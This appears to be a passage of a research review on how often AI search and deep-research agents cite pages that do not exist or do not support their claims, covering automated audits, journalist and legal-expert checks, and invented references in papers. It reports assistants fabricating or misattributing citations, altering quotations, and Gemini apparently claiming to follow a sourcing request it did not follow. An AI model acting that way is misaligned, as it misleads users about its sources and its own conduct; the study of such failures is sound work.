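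| Model | Non-resolving before | Non-resolving after | Status unknown after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, and a developer could easily add such a check, but it needs a capable model. The much smaller GPT-5 nano called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged, and 48 of them remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

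The remaining rates are probably higher than the table suggests. In the browser check, about 11% of links with unknown status were dead. If the same share were dead here, unknown links would add roughly one to two percentage points, more than the non-resolving rate after correction. A separate breakdown in the paper puts 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links in the dead or probably hallucinated groups, rather than 0.6%, perhaps because it includes links the model proposed and then dropped. The "before" figures may also come from the longer lists of search results. GPT-5.1 had 46 links per question in the main ExpertQA test and 11 in this one.

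The checker doesn't read the linked page. A model whose link is flagged as dead can replace it with any live page on the same topic, and the checker will accept it. That would turn a fabricated citation into an unsupported one, which is harder for a reader to notice. The experiment didn't measure whether the replacement links supported the claims.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

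*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026), a study from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, checked both. The researchers gave 14 language models the same kind of research agent, with web search and instructions on how to format citations. The questions came from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a collection of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

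The audit scores each claim-link pair in three ways. The link works if it returns readable content. It is relevant if an LLM judge finds that the page covers the same topic as the claim. It passes the fact check if the judge finds that the page supports the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
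| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
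| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked, but the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The other three, the open models Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions.

Links in these reports almost always lead to real pages about the right subject, so unsupported citations are hard to spot unless the reader searches the page for the specific number. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

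The links worked more often than in Rao and colleagues' study, even though a blocked page counted as a failure here. The agents' links probably came more directly from search results, and the pages had less time to disappear.

Several features of the method lower the support scores. The program that extracts claims applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Suppose a report about the earlier example trial contains this passage: "The trial enrolled 412 patients. Recruitment was slower than planned. Of those enrolled, 38 withdrew [1]." If page 1 gives only the number of withdrawals, the passage scores one out of three. If the citation applied only to its own sentence, the passage would score one out of one, and the other two sentences would count as uncited. The rule is reasonable, because writers often put one citation at the end of a passage to cover all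 of it. But when the writer meant to cite only the last sentence, the rule counts the uncited sentences as wrongly cited.

The fact check also compares each claim with one page at a time, as MiniCheck does, so it can mark a sentence that draws on two pages as unsupported by either one. Human judges in the study by Liu, Zhang and Liang would have accepted both citations.

Uncertain verdicts count as failures. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, about 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't specify whether the fact check had the same limit. If it did, any fact past that point would have counted as absent. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it but report no rate of agreement, so readers can't correct the scores for the judge's errors.

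The sample is also probably smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes. Every success rate in its results is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered 30 questions. For example, Pixtral Large's 16.7% is 5 out of 30, and no whole number out of 130 gives that percentage.

### From 2 to 150 tool calls

Onweller and colleagues then tested two of the models with seven different caps on the number of tool calls (searches and page visits). The table shows the share of claims that passed the fact check.

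| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 22, an average of 42 points. The paper reports this as a drop of "approximately 42%", but the average score fell from 79.3% to 37.3%, a relative drop of 53%. Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages.

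The proposed explanation is information overload, in which a model with more pages in its context is more likely to cite the wrong one for a fact. This is plausible, and the steady decline for both models is unlikely to be all noise. But a model that searches more also tends to write differently. It may combine facts from more pages in one sentence, which is then more likely to fail when the judge compares it with one page at a time. It may also write longer passages between citations, so that more sentences are assigned a link that was not meant for them. The experiment can't separate these effects from real errors because it did not adjust the scoring rules for changes in how the reports were written.

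The paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment, but the percentages are consistent with small samples. At 70 tool calls, Claude's relevance and support scores (97.9% and 61.7%) match 46 and 29 claims out of 47. At 100 calls, GPT-5.4's scores match 41 and 16 out of 43, though multiples of these numbers would also fit in both cases. In the main test, GPT-5 Mini averaged about 42 cited claims per report if it answered 30 questions, so some rows of the table may rest on one or two reports. At two tool calls, the scores would fit as few as 14 claims for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude.

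As a rough check on the experiment, frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls in the main test, where GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, 10 to 31 points above its scores at 70 to 150 calls in the experiment. That gap suggests that the choice of questions matters a lot. It is believable that scores fall as tool calls increase, especially between 2 and 10 calls for GPT-5.4, but the last drop, from 37% to 17%, could come from a single bad report.

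### Why the audits disagree

Different audits can give products with the same name quite different scores. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems in August 2025. Of the questions, 168 were leading ones about debated topics, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in various fields.

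One audit uses two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source the system listed. The first grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the second marks which sources support it, according to GPT-5. Citation accuracy is the number of cells marked in both grids divided by the number of citations. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are to a source that supports the statement, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The second grid has ten marked cells, and the answer cited the source in four of them, which gives a "thoroughness" of 40%. Unlike most audits, this one can reveal that an agent found a page that supports a statement but cited a different one.

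| Product | Du and colleagues, spring 2025 | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 50.3% |
| OpenAI's deep research mode | 78.0% | 79.1% |

Both audits used Jina Reader and an LLM judge to calculate a kind of citation precision. The products may have changed between spring and August, and OpenAI's had moved to GPT-5, but the audits also used different questions, and the quality of the judging differed. On 100 pairs, the LLM judge's verdicts in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' study had a correlation of 0.62 with human verdicts. The agreement Du and colleagues report would correspond to a correlation of about 0.88 if half their pairs were supported. As on the leaderboards, a judge that makes more mistakes lowers a high score.

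Some of the August figures also look unreliable. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in the text. For OpenAI's product, three measures are all 87.5% and a fourth is exactly 12.5%, which looks like a copying error. Perplexity's agent reportedly had 58% of its citations right but 97.5% of its relevant statements unsupported by any listed source. Based on the paper's averages, that would mean three or four correct citations per answer but only about one supported statement in every six answers, and it is hard to see how both could be true. The team excluded the roughly 15% of links that didn't load, so invented links again had no effect on the scores.

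The rule about earlier sentences could explain much of the difference between Du and colleagues' scores and those in the PricewaterhouseCoopers study. If 90 of 100 links support the sentence they follow, the score is 90%. If a program also attaches each link to one earlier sentence, and the linked pages support 30 of those earlier sentences, the score for the same reports falls to 120 out of 200, or 60%.

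A lower score can also reflect a broader standard. *DRACO* (2026) has 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity's research product, and graders score each report against criteria that experts helped to write. Rao and colleagues report that the best system scored 65% for citation quality. That is the share of available marks it earned, so it doesn't mean that 35% of its citations were wrong. *DREAM* (2026) scored two open research systems at about 5 and 1 out of 100, mainly because they seldom attached sources to their claims. An audit that checks only existing citations could have given the same systems a high score.

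*CiteAudit* (2026), which is sometimes quoted alongside these audits, tests programs that check scientific references rather than the agents that write them. It combines fake references found in real papers with others the team made by altering genuine ones. Rao and colleagues report that their own checker was 97% accurate on generated examples and 90% on real ones, while GPT-5.2's F1 fell from 96% to 33%. As with HaluBench, performance was worse on natural errors than on constructed ones. The 97% measures how well a program can spot fake references, not how many references in a research report are real.

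How an audit counts partial support can change its result more than any of these choices. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) asked three models about unsolved problems in biomedicine and checked 4,649 citations to papers that existed. An LLM judge found that 37.4% of the cited papers supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were the wrong paper. An audit could therefore report that 37% of these citations were supported if it counted only full support, or 84% if it also counted partial support. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so the full papers may support some of the claims it rated as partly supported.

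### Audits of newer agents

*OpenBioRQ* is among the few audits of models from 2026. DeepSeek-V4 cited the wrong paper 13.1% of the time, Qwen3.6 20.2%, and GLM-5.1 56.7%, though only 97 of GLM-5.1's citations were checked. GLM-5.1 judged all the citations, including its own. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same citations and also ranked GLM-5.1 last, with 64.9% wrong, but found fewer wrong papers overall (10.6%).

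Some research agents now rarely invent references but may still cite irrelevant ones. *BizSage* (2026), which introduces a research agent for business studies, reports no invented works among the agent's 894 citations, compared with five and two for two rival agents. But about 40% of the valid citations from one rival, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields, which a check for existence would not catch. BizSage's developers audited the citations themselves, checking whether the works existed and were on topic but not whether they supported particular claims.

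Other recent work avoids the live web. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare a report's sentences with the notes that the agent's components passed to its writer. This shows whether the writer or an earlier component mishandled those notes, but not whether the notes match the web pages.

*AgenticFinBench* (November 2026), a test of financial agents, separates several outcomes that older audits merge. Its auditor has the complete record of what the agent retrieved, and judges both whether that record supports each claim, which is close to faithfulness, and whether the claim is true. On truth, it labels claims it refuted separately from claims it could not settle. Both kinds of claim would have scored 0 under the PricewaterhouseCoopers study's rules.

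None of these audits covers the strongest agents available at the end of 2026, and their scores can't be combined to show a trend. *DRBench Pro* (2026), another November test, warns that comparisons between benchmarks have to account for differences in settings, model versions and definitions. To compare old and new agents fairly, one team would need to run both on the same questions with the same judge, and publish how many links failed to load.

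## Human checks of assistants in news, law and medicine

An automated audit can test whether a link works and whether the page supports the claim. But usually only someone who knows the subject will notice that the page is twenty years old, or that a higher court has since overturned the ruling it describes.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues ran the first human check of products that search the web, using judges to examine four generative search engines. Cited pages fully supported about 52% of the statements that needed a citation, ranging from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity. The judges also found that 74.5% of the citations supported the statement they were attached to.

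### Finding the article behind a passage

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools a task that is easy for an ordinary search engine. The *Columbia Journalism Review* published the results the next month in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

The team picked ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied a passage from each article, choosing passages for which a Google search returned the original in the first three results. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They checked by hand whether each answer gave the right article, publisher and address.

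The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. An answer that named the right article but gave a wrong web address counted as partially incorrect. This probably explains much of Grok 3's error rate, because 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages. DeepSeek credited 115 of its 200 passages to the wrong source. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, and never declined to answer.

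Some of the publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The tools couldn't be expected to identify articles they couldn't open, but they could have declined to answer. Only Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

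Few people use an assistant to trace a passage they already have, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often these tools misreport the news. The team also ran each query only once, and a second run would probably have given different answers. The result shows that a tool can identify the right article and still give a broken link.

### Journalists' ratings of news answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested assistants on more ordinary questions for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The 30 questions were based on real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity these questions in 14 languages.

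271 journalists from the broadcasters rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They checked accuracy, sourcing and context, and looked for opinions presented as fact and editorial comment that the assistant had added. For each criterion, they could report no issues, some issues or significant issues.

Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. The significant issues most often involved sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

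| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |

The 45% includes answers that left out important context and can include true answers that gave no sources, so it is not a hallucination rate. Missing sources affected Gemini most, since 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. The other three assistants together had significant issues in about 34% of their answers and significant sourcing issues in about 18%.

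Some of Gemini's problems may come from the wording of the questions, each of which began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". In 54% of its answers, Gemini made a sourcing claim that was wrong or that the journalists could not verify, typically by naming the broadcaster but linking to a different outlet or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU suggests that Gemini was claiming to follow the request without doing so, so people who don't name a preferred source might see this error less often.

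The broadcasters also have an interest in the result. Their report calls for more control over how AI companies use their content and for prominent links to the originals. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one assistant over another, but they may still have been strict with all four.

The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier, so the results can be roughly compared. The share of answers that the BBC rated as having a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. That drop is too large to be chance, but the broadcasters had to settle the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

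No repeat of the study seems to have appeared in 2026. DW, one of the participants, wrote in its summary, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, that the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis. But in July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

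In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Each question assumed a falsehood spread by China, Iran or Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. An assistant can do well on this test without citing a page that supports its answer, so the results don't show whether citations have improved since 2025.

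Some assistants still got breaking news badly wrong in early 2026, when *Wired* asked several about the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026).

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools advertised retrieval as the solution to hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in spring 2024 in *Hallucination-Free?*.

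The researchers wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

People with legal training scored each response by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement, or if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it. This definition is broader than unfaithfulness to the retrieved text, because it also covers answers that accurately repeat an outdated document. A response was incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no citations for its main claims, and accurate if it was correct and properly cited. The last column of the table excludes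 incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | About 17% | About 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the "Hallucinated" column only because most of its responses were incomplete. When it gave a complete response, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool.

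Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, while Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI had kept its error rate per word but written answers as long as Westlaw's, its hallucination rate would have been about 26%. Length could therefore explain roughly half the gap between their hallucination rates.

GPT-4 without search hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so retrieval seems to help. The scoring was fairly consistent, as a fourth scorer who had not seen the original labels agreed with 41 of 48 of them.

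Of Thomson Reuters' products, the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI. In *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters objected that it hadn't built this product for research into primary law, meaning statutes and court decisions, and had designed it to decline such questions. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" claim was about Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which the team had not tested. Both objections were reasonable, although Magesh and colleagues report that Thomson Reuters had refused them access to that tool three times. The company provided access after the first results came out, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

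Thomson Reuters then replied that its internal testing showed an accuracy of about 90%, "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The definition of accuracy can't explain the whole difference, because the Westlaw tool would have scored only 67% even if all its incomplete responses had counted as accurate. Trick questions can't explain it either, because the tools did best on the questions with false premises. Customers may ask easier questions, or the company's testers may have been more lenient. Outsiders would need the company's questions and scores to find out which.

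LexisNexis said in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucinations. That can be true if a hallucinated citation means only a link to a document that doesn't exist. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024), writing as Westlaw's head of product management, proposed "errors" instead, because many people take "hallucination" to mean only a fabrication. His point is sound, and it also shows why a buyer should ask which kinds of error a "hallucination-free" product claims to exclude.

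LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, so the rates describe products from spring 2024 and shouldn't be applied to current ones.

### Medical answers

The SourceCheckup project examined whether the sources that language models cite support their medical statements. According to a summary in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, a working link did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even from models with retrieval. The article also describes an audit that tested five chatbots with adversarial prompts, written to provoke mistakes, so its results may be a poor guide to routine use.

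Some medical studies test models without a search step. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, for example, tested the references that models gave for ten neurocritical care topics chosen by one specialist. Because the models couldn't search, the study measures how well they recall references from memory. A browsing assistant could do much better or fail in other ways.

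Such studies are small partly because checking takes so long. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* tested four models on the kind of background information that goes into a review of medical evidence. Only Perplexity gave scientific citations, and the other three gave none even when asked. Evaluating and fact-checking the answers took between 10 minutes and an hour per review. In the EBU study, journalists reported that a single answer could take several hours to check.

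### Errors that experts catch and detectors miss

A program that only compares an answer with its source cannot catch errors that the source supports. Magesh and colleagues give an example from Lexis+ AI, which described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current. The tool cited a real case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned. But the passage it used explains the rule from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer is faithful to the passage, so a detector should pass it, but a lawyer who relied on it would get the law wrong.

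An assistant's answer can match its source and still mislead readers if the source is outdated or satirical. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity presented remarks from a satirical column as a factual account of why people dislike Tesla. To catch such errors, an assessor has to consider when the source was written or what kind of text it is.

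In other cases, the source contains evidence against the answer, but that evidence is easy to overlook. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognized players' intellectual property rights in the game Second Life. The judge had only described an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant. Nearly all the answer's words appear in the ruling, so a detector that measures similarity would give it a high score. The same tool wrote that the Supreme Court had established a rule in *Robers v. United States* when the court had held the opposite. A small entailment model can identify who did what in a single sentence, but a judge may set out an argument over several pages before rejecting it, and a detector that processes short chunks may check the answer against the argument alone.

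Quotations must meet a stricter standard than other statements because they have to match the source's exact words. A BBC article quoted a union leader, Sharon Graham, as complaining of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions" with no "compensation", and kept the quotation marks. The new wording would be faithful as a paraphrase but is false as a quotation, so a detector that accepts paraphrases is likely to miss the error. A search for the exact words would catch it, unless the assistant had translated the quotation.

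Assistants sometimes attribute an accurate quotation to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the cited article correctly attributes the phrase to the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with those quotations. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini.

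### Limits of the human checks

The rates depend heavily on the questions. 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% when the question was how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The news study had only 30 shared questions, so replacing a few could have moved its overall rate by several points. The legal study had more questions, but its hallucination rates have a margin of sampling error of about 5 to 7 points.

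Products can also change before the results of human checks are published. ChatGPT's free version used GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it, but had switched to GPT-5 by the time their report appeared five months later.

The checks were also limited because the assessors saw only the answer and its links. Perplexity's free version correctly identified ten passages from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, even though the publisher blocked Perplexity's crawler. The Tow Center could not tell whether the tool had ignored the block or found the text somewhere else.

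This also makes it hard to trace an error to its cause. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing that case. They suspect the tool writes its answer first and adds citations later, omitting cases that Westlaw flags as no longer good law. If so, the statements most likely to be wrong are the hardest to check because they lack those citations. Testing this would require a record of what the tool retrieved and when, which only the company has.

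### False references in print

Invented references have also appeared in court filings, government reports and journals. In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell blamed AI hallucinations for errors in a court filing. A US government report on children's health contained fake citations. In December 2025, a professor at the University of Hong Kong stepped down as associate dean over AI-generated references.

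Such cases show that false references spread and cause harm, but they seldom reveal whether the AI tool had searched for its sources or written the references from memory. They therefore don't give the error rate of browsing agents, because models without search invent references far more often. In an experiment summarized by Rao and colleagues, only 64% to 68% of the references that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggested from memory were to real papers.

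To measure how far hallucinated references have spread across science, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. A program looked up each title in two large databases and found a match for 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and corrected titles the program had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. The team searched for those in Google Scholar.

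A real reference may go unmatched because it cites an obscure book or contains a typing error, so Zhao and colleagues used the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later increase to AI. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which specializes in social science and law. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

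This number estimates a total, and the method can't establish with certainty which references are false. Nearly two-thirds of the monthly count in August came from PubMed Central, where the team examined a 10% sample and apparently scaled it up. The estimate also depends on the assumption that ordinary mismatches would have stayed at their earlier rate. If authors began to cite more recent works that the databases had not yet indexed, some of the excess would be real papers. However, the team counted only invented titles, so the estimate leaves out real titles with made-up authors. The link to AI is fairly convincing because the excess was higher in fields and individual papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use.

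The percentages can't be read as error rates for an AI tool either, because they are shares of all references, including those people found without AI, and because authors could remove false references before posting a paper. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the sharp rise from mid-2024 may reflect the arrival of AI search and research agents. That is possible, but the papers don't record which tools their authors used, and more people using models without search could have caused the same rise.

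Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. A smaller audit, *GhostCite* (2026), covered 56,381 papers from leading AI and computer security conferences and flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million citations as potentially problematic, about one in 870.

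Editors and reviewers miss many nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed its moderators. They also checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the apparently invented references remained.

An invented reference becomes harder to detect once it is in print. Google Scholar lists works that other papers cite, and a growing number of its entries are for publications that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference could pass their check if enough authors had copied it.

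## Why browsing agents still fabricate citations

A model without a search tool has to write its references from memory, so some of them will be false. A browsing agent could copy the URLs of real pages from its context, but audits have still found links to pages that apparently never existed, and many more links to real pages that don't support the claim. These failures need separate explanations, because an agent that copies every URL correctly can still cite the wrong page for a claim.

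### Loss between steps

Many deep research agents consist of several smaller agents that pass text to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* compares this to a game of telephone. When one agent summarizes another's notes, it can change a fact or omit its citation. The paper looks for these errors in Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026.

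In all three systems, searchers extract or summarize text from web pages, researchers turn it into notes with citations, and an orchestrator directs the work and assembles the report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

The test compares each sentence only with the text received by the agent that wrote it. An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, first copies out the input passages that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination. Otherwise, the judge sets aside the passages that have no citation and checks whether the rest are still enough. It then repeats the check using only passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. This gives four types of error, shown here with examples from AI-Q.

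| Error type | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs don't fully support the sentence | A sentence on what Japanese consumers would pay for food safety makes two points that are not in the notes |
| Uncited input reliance | The sentence needs a passage that had no citation | An explanation of how an investment model shows which data it used comes from an uncited summary |
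| Uncited output | The input had a citation, but the sentence has none | The notes cite Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter for its plan to keep most major holdings, and the report doesn't |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence cites some of its sources but not all | The cited press release gives PwC's $1 billion AI investment, but not its size as a share of annual income |

To trace an error in a finished report, the program tests the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator handled the sentence correctly, the program moves back to the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continues until it finds a mistake or reaches a web page.

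The team ran each system on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. The table gives the share of sampled sentences or extracts with a mistake, followed by two figures for the finished reports.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
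| Planner | 22.0% | No such agent | No such agent |
| Reporter | No such agent | 61.6% | No such agent |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Citation recall of the report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Report errors that began with the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

The searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarize one page at a time, while AI-Q's summaries cover several pages. Combining pages may therefore cause many of the mistakes, but different programs wrote the summaries, so other differences between the programs could also explain them.

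AI-Q's orchestrator made 200 of the 236 errors that the program traced. About 30% of these errors were hallucinations, compared with 31% of all errors in AI-Q's reports. In the rest, the orchestrator repeated its inputs accurately but lost a citation or relied on uncited text. The comparison to a game of telephone therefore fits AI-Q's citations better than its content.

The tracing method also tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator, because it starts there and stops at the first mistake. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without the citation, the program records the missing citation and doesn't trace the figure back to the researcher. AI-Q's researchers, which make mistakes in 70.8% of their sentences, may therefore cause more of the report errors than the 14.8% attributed to them.

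TrajectoryKit fails differently. Hallucinations make up 95% of its report errors, and it repeatedly invents a precise statistic and links to a page that doesn't contain it. It runs the small open model gpt-oss-20b at every stage, while the other two systems use stronger models for their orchestrators. The paper suggests that model strength matters more than how the agents are arranged. That is plausible, but the team didn't test it by swapping models within one system.

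To check the automated judge, two annotators independently labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The first two annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.71. The judge's verdict matched the final label 76% of the time. Tracing an error to its origin can take several verdicts in a row, so the origins are less certain than a figure like 84.7% implies.

The team then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages they cited, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation.

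| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

The quality scores of the reports barely changed. The recall figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so a gain of 5 points could be chance, although a question-by-question comparison might give a firmer answer. The choice of questions changes the score by about as much as that gain, since the original system scored 58.7% on the first 20 questions and 64.5% on all 50. With the added instruction, the share of the orchestrator's errors that involved citations fell from 70% to 60%. The instruction seems to have helped more with missing citations than with invented content.

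Commercial agents also attribute claims to the wrong retrieved page. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, xAI and Salesforce on DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 questions. They chose 75 of the questions because two other agents had hallucinated heavily on them, and made the other 25 unanswerable by changing a detail. They count a claim as fabricated if nothing the agent retrieved supports it, and as misattributed if the cited page doesn't support it but another retrieved page does.

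Each agent fabricated between 10% and 15% of its claims and misattributed between 7% and 21%. When an agent misattributed a claim, it had already found a page that would have supported the claim. Some claims counted as fabricated may also have had a source, because the team reconstructed the agents' steps from what the agents' websites displayed, which may not include everything the agents read.

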